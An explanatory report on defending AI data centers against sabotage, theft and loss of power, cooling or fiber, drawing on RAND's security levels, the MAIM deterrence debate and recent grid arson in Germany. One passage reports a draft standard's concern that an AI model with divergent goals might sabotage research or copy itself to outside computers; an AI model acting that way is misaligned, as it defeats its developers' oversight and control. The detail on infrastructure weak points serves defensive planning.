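# Protecting AI data centers from sabotage and from interruption of their data links

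## What an AI data center is and what it depends on

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of servers with specialized chips for training and running AI models. These chips, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Accelerators need electricity, cooling, fiber-optic lines and people with keys and passwords, so an attacker has several ways to try to stop the computing, corrupt it or steal from it.

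Older kinds of data center have the same dependencies. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) find that AI data centers are denser and more exposed to outsiders than scientific supercomputers. They also find no established security standards written specifically for AI data centers. The draft covers only the computing, and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, and the staff to a separate effort.

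### From a question to an answer

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the encrypted text crosses the internet to a fiber line that ends inside the data center. Guo and Tomlinson divide what lies behind that line into four zones, and the question enters through the access zone. There, an AI gateway, the shared entry point for outside requests, checks the account, screens the text, enforces usage limits and picks a server with spare capacity. It often also logs the exchange.

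The server sits in the computing zone. Software breaks the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in fast memory packaged beside the accelerator. The accelerator runs the tokens through the weights to produce one new token, then repeats the process for the next. It keeps intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute everything for each token. Large models need several accelerators, which exchange partial results over short, very fast links.

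When a question needs fresh information, the system may fetch documents from the storage zone or from a customer's database elsewhere, which opens another path across the boundary. The finished answer returns through the gateway and leaves over the fiber.

Administrators work from the management zone, where they can reach each server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that can restart the machine or replace its low-level software even when the operating system is down. Far fewer people use this route than use the gateway, but each of them can do far more harm.

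Answering requests this way is called inference. Training comes earlier and produces the weights. A batch of data goes through the model, the accelerators calculate how each weight should change to make the output slightly less wrong, and they combine their results before the next batch. This repeats for weeks or months. Because the chips must finish each batch together, one failed machine can halt the run, and Guo and Tomlinson note that at this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, even without an attacker. Operators therefore save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can resume.

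Training and inference also differ in what they send across the site's boundary. Inference exchanges data with unknown outside users all day. Training moves enormous amounts of data among the accelerators, but most of that traffic can stay on site once the training data has arrived, unless the run spans several sites, such as those Microsoft connects with dedicated fiber.

After training, a model's weights are a set of files. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own hardware without paying for the training. Every group of accelerators that answers requests needs the weights in memory, so the owner cannot keep the only copy locked away.

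### Electricity in, heat out

Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, a central distributor splits the power among the halls and the cooling plant, and a power distribution unit in each rack (the tall frame that holds the servers) passes it to the machines. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) attributes 70 to 90 percent of the electricity use to computing hardware and 10 to 30 percent to cooling. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a couple of minutes.

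Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Air or liquid carries the heat to equipment outside the hall. That equipment may be chillers, which release the heat into the outside air, or cooling towers, which evaporate water to remove it. A site with cooling towers depends on a water supply as well as a power supply.

The power each rack draws largely determines which cooling method is adequate. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) collect estimates from other people's surveys of 30 to 250 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers, with liquid cooling necessary above about 100 kilowatts. They expect these figures to date quickly. Pilz and Heim equate one megawatt with about 1,000 US households, so a 100-kilowatt rack, which takes up about as much floor as a wardrobe, draws as much power as about 100 homes.

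Losing each supply has a different effect. The chips stop without power, and without cooling they have to slow down or shut off before they overheat. If someone cuts the fiber, the chips still work and a training run on a single site may carry on, but users get no answers. A facility's ride-through time is how long it keeps working after a supply stops, and a site can have plenty of it for power but very little for cooling.

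### How large the sites are, and how easy to find

The best public figures on the size of AI data centers come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures size by IT power, the power capacity available to the computing hardware alone. It also counts chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their peak performance. Two of the largest sites are New Carlisle in Indiana and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

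| Site and stage | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, October 2025 | about 500,000 Trainium2 | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | no public count | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | at least 440,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Colossus 2, Epoch AI's overview | no public count | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

The New Carlisle rows come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which bases its chip count on an interview with the head of Amazon's cloud business. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported a larger count of one million Trainium2 chips for the same project, but those chips are spread over three states. The count in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* is firmer because it adds up figures that SpaceX, the parent company, gave in a filing for investors.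 That count implies a little over two kilowatts of IT power per chip.

The power figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, still lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranks New Carlisle first, but the overview with the higher figure appears to be newer. According to the ranking, about 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures for data centers exclude cooling and other overhead. With overhead included at Epoch AI's default ratio for Amazon, the whole New Carlisle site would need about 1,240 megawatts at full load.

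Defending a data center is more complicated when the company using the chips doesn't own them. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses them. SpaceXAI owns those at Colossus 2, where Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor among the users. The company whose model weights are in the building may therefore have no say in who guards it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to worry that a tenant's code is hostile.

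Data centers like these are almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features visible from above that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Public documents provide much of the remaining information. Diesel generators pollute, so they normally require an air quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications, sometimes with blueprints. To locate one Amazon site in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff needed only a press report naming the county and satellite images. They found freshly cleared land in the images and recognized the buildings from another Amazon site.

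Epoch AI has cataloged 99 sites by this method, and it estimated in November 2026 that its database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78). A state with its own satellites should do better. Some details stay hidden, since certain Amazon buildings show no obvious cooling equipment and outsiders often can't tell which company is using which part of a site. But a defender should assume that a serious attacker has the address, and the building can't be moved. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026.

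### What it means to protect one

Security specialists have three aims: confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret; integrity, which means that systems and data stay unaltered; and availability, which means that the service stays up. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for sites that expect attack by the most capable states, applies all three to the most advanced models, the research behind them, the data that goes in and the answers that come out.

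Stealing a model's weights and distilling the model both breach confidentiality. In distillation, an attacker asks the model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. This requires no break-in, because the attacker only needs the model's replies to queries that may look legitimate.

Sabotage, meaning deliberate damage, disruption or corruption, threatens the other two aims, integrity and availability. Planting harmful examples in the training data or altering the weights in memory attacks integrity. Cutting the power, cooling or fiber attacks availability, as does flooding the gateway with prompts that take an unusual amount of computation. An insider can threaten all three aims, depending on what their job gives them access to.

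Attacks on integrity are probably the hardest of these to notice. Operators notice within seconds when a data hall loses power, but a corrupted model may go on giving plausible answers. Some defective chips also pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong results without warning, so a defender who finds an error can't assume that an attacker caused it.

In this report, physical security means protecting the site, its equipment and its supply lines against intrusion, explosives, fire, and radio or electromagnetic interference. Social security means protection against threats that come through people: insiders, deception, coercion and public hostility. Clancy and Naugle argue that a foreign state could amplify local resentment of data centers and of the electrical and water projects that supply them.

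People use the word "protected" for four different outcomes. In an attack on a site's grid connection, for example, the defender has prevented the attack if the attackers give up beforehand or never reach the equipment, and delayed it if fences and locks hold them up until guards or police arrive. The site has survived the attack if the power goes out but batteries and generators keep the chips running. It has recovered if everything stops, staff repair the damage, and training resumes from a checkpoint. An operator could truthfully call the site protected in any of these cases, but the difference matters a great deal to a customer who needs an answer from a model that afternoon.

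Recovery can also be slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but a very long time to wait for a service to return. The theft of model weights can't really be undone, because nobody can make the thief's copy secret again. Confidentiality therefore depends almost entirely on preventing theft and on delaying thieves long enough for someone to intervene.

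Physical protection alone cannot isolate an AI data center, because data must flow in and out. A site that serves the public can't cut its outside connections without ending that service. A site used only for training and internal work has more room to restrict them. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect such a site's network from the outside world (an air gap) and cap how much data can leave the area that holds the model weights. Even so, their design admits outside data after screening and allows encrypted links between sites. The case against relying on physical protection alone is strongest if an attacker can still do serious harm through flows this narrow.

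## Deciding which attackers to plan for

No data center is secure against everyone. A fence and a guard will stop a trespasser, but not a missile or a hacker who has an administrator's password. An operator therefore has to decide which attackers the site should stop, and what resources those attackers might have, before anyone can judge whether its defenses are good enough. Security specialists call the result a threat model.

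### RAND's scale for theft

The term "SL5" refers to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), which sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. The categories describe operations rather than organizations. A skilled hacker group's random attacks count as OC2, for example. A leading intelligence agency's routine work counts as OC4, while the few operations its government cares about most count as OC5.

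| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud data centers |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic | Individual professionals, skilled groups on low-priority attacks | Guards, visitor logs, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Searches for intruders and hidden devices, two independent security layers |
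| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on output, no devices near the weights, four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations | The most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

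RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each method. A countermeasure generally belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but not for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only planned for criminals may not have considered them.

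The scale is much less certain at the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also defines the higher levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

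In their 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state backs the operation with its own infrastructure and with access it has built up over decades. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so even a superpower could probably afford only a few operations this large at once.

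RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. The budget therefore shouldn't be treated as the price of breaking in. The main customer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is an AI company close to automating its own research. A rival state might want to steal that company's models or stop it from finishing them.

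### Why sabotage needs a different list

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them to others.

The omission matters because a thief has to get something out of the building, while a saboteur only has to get something in or damage a supply line outside the fence. A limit on how much data can leave, which seriously hinders a thief, therefore does nothing to stop an arsonist. Some measures against theft can even make the effects of sabotage worse. At SL5, for instance, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That rule protects the weights but could lengthen an outage.

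RAND's categories also rank attackers by capability, so each attacker can do everything the weaker ones can. Saboteurs are harder to rank, because one technician with the right access may be able to do more damage than a well-funded extremist group. Motive also matters, since a criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to keep the damage reversible, and a state that wants to stay hidden has a reason to keep it small. The table below therefore sorts saboteurs by who they are and what they want.

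| Attacker | Means | Aim | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Simple tools, little planning | Excitement or a grudge | At least 11 cuts to fiber cables in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014 and 2015, which the FBI investigated |
| Extremist group | Arson or explosives, some planning | Publicity, or an end to a project it opposes | An arson attack on a power pylon that stopped Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days in March 2024, claimed by a far-left group |
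| Criminal | Stolen passwords, ransomware | Money | SamSam ransomware, which reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND |
| Insider | Valid access, knowledge of the site | Revenge, money, or relief from blackmail | A former Cisco engineer who deleted 456 virtual machines in 2018 and shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts |
| State acting covertly | Expert hackers, recruited insiders, tampered equipment | Slowing a rival without getting caught | Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges |
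| State acting openly | Drones, missiles, large cyberattacks | Weakening or coercing an enemy | Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centers on March 1, 2026 |

Some of these precedents fit better than others. The FBI asked the public for help finding the Bay Area culprits, so classing them as vandals is a guess. Tesla's factory isn't a data center, but it depends on the grid in much the same way. The Cisco engineer had already left the company, so his case shows the risk of former employees keeping their access as much as the risk of hostile employees.

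Of the six, only Iran struck a data center building. The vandals and the extremists attacked lines outside the fence, and the criminals, the engineer and the makers of Stuxnet did their damage through software. Stronger walls would have made little difference in those five cases.

Thiergart and colleagues cover both sabotage and theft, but they let operators decide whether to plan for sabotage or only for the theft of weights and encryption keys. That decision determines which of the US government's construction rules for secret facilities apply to the site. They also count AI models as possible insiders, because a model whose goals differ from its developers' might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers, but their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

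An attack aimed at someone else can also damage a site. RAND puts the total cost of NotPetya, malicious software that wiped computers at many organizations, at more than $10 billion. A threat model that covers only attackers who would want to target the site would miss this kind of damage.

### The case against full protection

Planning for attacks by states, unlike planning for vandals, raises the question of whether complete protection would be a good thing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the world may be safer if the great powers can sabotage one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The summary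 of their argument below includes some details from *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics.

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. If it lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger as well.
2. Rivals can't rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would rather stop the project than wait to see how it turns out.
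3. They have the means to stop it. Leading AI projects need enormous buildings that give off too much heat to put underground easily, they depend on fragile chip supply chains, and most AI companies have weak security by the standards of a capable state.
4. States would start with espionage and covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, much as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. If that failed, they would move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and eventually to strikes on the data centers.
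5. Each government expects its rivals to do this, so a race for sole control of superintelligence no longer looks winnable, and governments hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage.

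If mutual vulnerability keeps the peace, a data center that no rival could damage would threaten it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to build such sites, which is awkward for anyone whose job is to protect a data center. They also consider security strong enough to keep out a superpower implausible.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that deterrence through mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing AI technology, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

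It's hard to see how an engineer would achieve that balance in software, because a flaw left open for one intelligence agency is open to anyone who finds it. It's easier with buildings, because criminals don't have cruise missiles. A data center above ground can be vulnerable to states and still keep nearly everyone else out.

Much of the criticism concerns how a state would know when to act. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that the limits a rival must not cross are unclear and that nobody could monitor them reliably. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human researchers is a usable limit. Abecassis objects that such systems could produce superintelligence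 within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out where that threshold lies. This is a fair point about how governments behave, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing. A satellite that can count the cooling units on a roof can't detect what the chips underneath are computing.

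Escalation is the other main worry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also question whether the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a state would lose about as much by abandoning an AI project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of premature attack comes from the race and would exist without their proposal. In their view, inspections and an agreed order of escalation would reduce that danger. A state that continued its project despite the threat would at least have to divert money from research to protection, which would reveal its intentions.

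But a government could also strengthen its data centers because it fears an unprovoked attack, and its rivals might have no way to tell which reason it had.

Covert sabotage has stronger historical precedent than strikes. Barnett and Scher cite US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, US cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. They doubt that leaders would go as far as destroying data centers, which would be a dramatic escalation in US–China relations. Hendrycks and Khoja point to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons as a model for acting early, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes in 2026 show that a state will openly attack commercial data centers, but not that one nuclear power would bomb another's AI project to prevent it from succeeding.

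Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, he and Oscar Delaney argue that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated its research could turn a short lead into a very long one.

The scheme also depends on computing staying in large, visible places. Barnett and Scher accept that a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, might be relatively easy to sabotage. But if a dangerous ability needed only a little further training of an existing model, rivals might get no warning, and there might be no obvious building to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects require billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centers. That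 is true of the largest projects, but it doesn't address the case where a small training run is enough. Barnett and Scher add that each act of sabotage gives the victim a chance to fix the weakness, so saboteurs may eventually run out of methods.

Some researchers would instead make AI harder to disrupt. A rival has less reason to strike early if the strike wouldn't achieve much. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

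Both camps draw on the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller are inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, while Barnett and Scher recall that a 1972 treaty limited missile defenses because they might undermine deterrence. The two camps seem to disagree about whether the greater danger is a state racing ahead because nobody can stop it or one attacking because it thinks it must, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

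Both camps want to keep criminals, terrorists and lone insiders out of data centers. They disagree about the most capable states and the few projects those states might fear, so most operators don't have to settle the dispute.

### An example: a 300-megawatt commercial site

Suppose a company owns a site with 300 megawatts of IT power, enough for roughly 140,000 chips at Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips. It rents the chips to several customers, who mostly use them for inference, and one customer keeps the weights of a leading model there. The company also has some spare capacity at a second site in another region.

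For each attacker, the operator needs to ask how likely an attack is, whether a private company could realistically stop it, and whether the company could undo the damage. If the damage is reversible and stopping the attack would cost too much, planning to recover instead is reasonable.

The site should withstand vandals and small extremist groups. Their attacks need little money or skill, so the operator should expect some over the life of the building. Fences, locks and guards protect the buildings, but the precedents involved lines outside the fence. The site should therefore also keep running after losing any single power line or fiber route. A group that cut several at once might still shut the site down, so the operator should also plan how to recover.

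Criminals are more likely to attack through the network, where the guards can't stop them. The site should withstand these attacks wherever they could reach the model weights or the controls for power and cooling. The office computers are less critical, and restoring them from backups may be enough.

A sensible goal for insider threats is to prevent any single person from copying the weights or shutting down more than one data hall. The operator can accept that a trusted technician might wreck a few racks before anyone intervenes, because racks are replaceable. Protecting the weights from insiders and organized criminals corresponds to SL3 on RAND's scale.

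A commercial operator can't count on keeping a determined intelligence agency out for years, so its plans for covert action by a state have to treat theft and sabotage differently. It can prepare to recover from sabotage by keeping spare parts and clean copies of its software and by checking regularly for corrupted results, but it can't recover stolen weights. If a foreign state's possession of the model would be a disaster, the customer should keep the weights somewhere else. SL4 protection might stop a state's routine operations, but this site can't offer SL5 while it serves the public over the internet.

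The operator should plan to recover from missiles or a large drone attack, not to stop them, because air defense is a job for governments. Iran's choice of targets suggests that being commercial won't protect a site. The operator can protect its staff, keep copies of essential data elsewhere, and move the most urgent work to its other site. Rebuilding could take a year or two, so recovery for customers mostly means running their work on another company's chips.

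These choices depend more on what the chips are used for than on the size of the site. If the customer with the leading model began using it there to automate AI research, the site could become a target for the operations that Thiergart and colleagues describe, and the operator might not know that anything had changed. The rental contract should therefore require customers to disclose such work before it starts.

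## Keeping the power on

A site's ride-through time for power depends on its batteries and generators, because the grid, the substation and the transformers hold no reserve.

### From the grid to the rack

| Stage | What it does | How long it can cover | What its failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Supplies the site in normal operation | Indefinitely | A dip of a few hundredths of a second, or an outage of hours or days |
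| Substation | Links the site to high-voltage lines and cuts off faulty sections | Stores nothing | Part or all of the site loses grid power |
| Transformers | Lower the voltage | Store nothing | A sudden loss of supply, sometimes with a fire, and a very long wait for a replacement |
| Batteries | Carry the load while the generators start | Minutes | The chips stop at once if no generator is ready |
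| Generators | Carry the load through a long outage | Until the fuel runs out | Some halls go dark, or all of them when the tanks are empty |
| Racks | Convert the power to the low voltage that chips use | A fraction of a second | One rack stops, which may halt a training run |

The batteries belong to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three common designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts from one bank of batteries, while smaller units inside the racks handle 3 to 4 kilowatts each. The third design uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

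All three only have to last until an engine is running, so the handover to the generators is the riskiest moment of an outage. An engine that has stood unused for months may not start, and one that runs smoothly without a load can still fail when it has to power a data hall. Operators therefore need to run their generators regularly and under real load.

### Why spare equipment isn't enough

Engineers use the letter N for the number of units a site needs. N+1 means one spare, and 2N means two complete sets. A 100-megawatt site with 5-megawatt UPS units needs 20 of them. With N+1 it would have 21 and could keep running if any one failed. With 2N it would have two sets of 20 and could keep running if a whole set failed. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes 2N as the typical arrangement at the largest data centers, where two independent feeds supply the critical equipment.

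Two power feeds give much better protection if their failures are independent. If each feed is out of service for one hour in every thousand and the failures are unrelated, both will be out together for one hour in a million, or about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each feed's lost time instead comes from something they share, such as a cable trench, both will be out together for about one hour in 10,000. That is nearly an hour a year, about a hundred times as long as with independent feeds.

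Engineers call this common-cause failure. These figures understate the risk from an attack, since an attacker can look for the trench. Two feeds may also share a switch room, a fuel tank or a version of the control software, and an intruder in the building controls might be able to switch off both. An operator who has paid for 2N should trace each feed back to its own substation and note every place where the two meet.

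### The arithmetic for 100 megawatts

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, and its operator wants five minutes of battery power and 48 hours of diesel. A large generator burns roughly 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour.

- **Batteries:** 100 megawatts × 5/60 of an hour ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours
- **Diesel:** 100,000 kilowatts × 48 hours × 0.27 liters ≈ 1.3 million liters

In practice, the batteries would have to be somewhat larger because they lose capacity with age. Five minutes is plenty if the generators work. If they don't, it may be enough time to save a checkpoint, but not to repair an engine.

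The diesel would fill about half an Olympic swimming pool. At full load the site burns 27,000 liters an hour, so once the tanks are empty it needs a 30,000-liter tanker truck about every 67 minutes.

Refueling the generators during a storm mostly requires having the right contracts, but it is much harder during an attack. Police may have closed the roads, and hospitals in the same blackout need fuel too. Each truck also brings tons of flammable liquid through the gate when the guards are busiest. The operator should know in advance which companies and drivers to expect, inspect the trucks well away from the buildings, and test the fuel before it goes into the main tanks. Several separate tanks are better than one because a bad delivery then can't stop every generator.

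Using less power is more dependable than arranging more fuel trucks. If the operator pauses training and runs only 20 megawatts of urgent work, the same 1.3 million liters of fuel last about ten days. The operator and its customers need to agree beforehand on what counts as urgent, because each customer will have its own view during an outage.

### Attacks on lines and substations

In the best-known American case, on April 16, 2013, attackers cut fiber-optic cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California. They then shot at its transformers from outside the fence, damaging 17. The fence did not stop the bullets. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the repairs took almost a month and cost more than $15 million.

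Berlin has had several attacks recently. The worst began on January 3, 2026, when a fire destroyed several high-voltage cables near a heat and power station, according to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*. About 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost electricity in freezing weather. The outage affected hospitals, and mobile phone networks failed in some districts. A far-left group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and cited the growing power demand of AI data centers as one of its reasons.

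An official timeline given to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, shows that someone noticed the fire at 6:12 a.m., only 14 minutes before the power failed. One district had most of its supply back the next afternoon, but the last customers waited until 8:30 p.m. on January 7, about 110 hours after the failure. *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), by the grid operator Stromnetz Berlin, calls it the longest power cut in the city's post-war history. The operator had restored supply partly through temporary connections, and it warned of further short interruptions while it moved customers to the completed line. A data center in that position should keep its generators ready for several days after the power returns.

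The 100-megawatt site in the example would have run out of diesel less than halfway through the outage. To run at full load for the remaining 62 hours, it would have needed about 56 tanker trucks of fuel. At 20 megawatts, it would have needed none.

The Berlin attack was also a clear case of common-cause failure. In a question to the government, a member of Berlin's state parliament pointed out that several high-capacity lines ran through a single point near a cable bridge before separating to supply different areas. On a map of those areas, the lines might have looked like independent routes.

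Better security at substations and other critical points didn't prevent the January attack. The Berlin government told the state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that the grid operator Stromnetz Berlin had reviewed its risks after an earlier attack in the Johannisthal district and had already strengthened protection at those sites by January. The government added that nobody could completely rule out attacks by determined criminals.

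Two more cases followed in Germany. On June 8, 2026, a large part of Reutlingen, in the southwest, lost power after a substation fire. ntv's *Großflächiger Stromausfall in Reutlingen* (2026) reported damage of several million euros and signs of arson, including a damaged fence.

On October 5, someone set fire to old tires and rubbish under another Berlin cable bridge, in Marzahn. According to Berliner Abendblatt's *Brandanschlag auf Stromleitungen*, the fire damaged two 110-kilovolt cables and several smaller ones, but the general outage lasted only a moment. The grid operator had to disconnect 19 businesses and supply them from an emergency generator. Police at first saw no political motive. Two days later, *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reported that a previously unknown group calling itself "Kinder des Zorns" (Children of Wrath) had claimed the attack in an anticapitalist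 letter.

These attacks required little equipment, and their effects ranged from a flicker to more than four days without power. A data center operator can't guard a utility's many kilometers of lines, but it can ask for feeds from two substations over separate routes and put solid walls around its own transformers to block gunfire from the road.

### The wait for a new transformer

Berlin's crews restored power in days by laying temporary lines. Replacing a large transformer takes far longer, because manufacturers have to design, test and certify each one individually. Estimates of the wait vary widely:

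| Who gives the estimate | Equipment | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, from a survey in the second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks on average |
| The same survey | Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average |
| Analysts at PwC, in May 2026 | High-capacity transformers | Up to four years |
| Rystad Energy, a consultancy | Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest |
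| Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker | Standard substation transformers | 12 to 14 months once the buyer approves the drawings |

The survey results and Tarver's figure come from Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, PwC's from ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), and Rystad's from its own *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*. Tarver says there is no shortage and blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. He sells transformers, and Power Magazine notes that his claim is hard to check. His figure also excludes the time before the drawings are ready. Two to three years seems a sensible planning assumption for a large unit ordered after an attack.

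The slow approval of new suppliers also has a security purpose. A company that urgently needs a transformer may accept one from an uninspected factory, and a state could use tampered equipment to sabotage a site from a distance. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over threats to the US power system from foreign-made electrical equipment.

Diesel can't cover a wait this long, since running the 100-megawatt site at full load for a year would take about 237 million liters. The only good solution is to own a spare transformer of the right type in advance and store it far enough from the others that one fire or explosion can't destroy them all. It should also be close to where the site would need it, because transport alone can add months. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, large transformers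 often weigh 100 to 400 tons, and some can travel only on one of about 10 suitable railcars in the United States.

### Making electricity on site

If lines and substations are so exposed, a data center might do better to generate its own power. Many developers want to do so anyway because they can't wait for a grid connection. *Not just Nvidia* cites a consultancy's estimate that connection delays can reach 24 months in some emerging markets and more than eight years in major developed ones.

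| Supply | How long it could run 100 megawatts | What it needs from outside | Main concern in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Indefinitely | Transmission lines and substations | Long, exposed routes that the operator doesn't control |
| On-site gas | As long as gas arrives | Usually a pipeline, plus specialized spare parts | Loss of the pipeline or of several turbines |
| On-site diesel | 48 hours with 1.3 million liters | Tanker trucks | Refueling |
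| Batteries | 5 minutes with 8.3 megawatt-hours, 48 hours with 4,800 | Another source to recharge them | They run flat |

Gas turbines free a site from the grid but make it depend on a pipeline, since few sites could store enough gas to run for long without one. A buried pipeline is harder to set on fire than a cable bridge, but a site with only one pipeline has no backup if it fails. Batteries react faster than any engine and need no fuel deliveries, but a battery that could replace two days of diesel would have to be almost 600 times as large as one that lasts five minutes.

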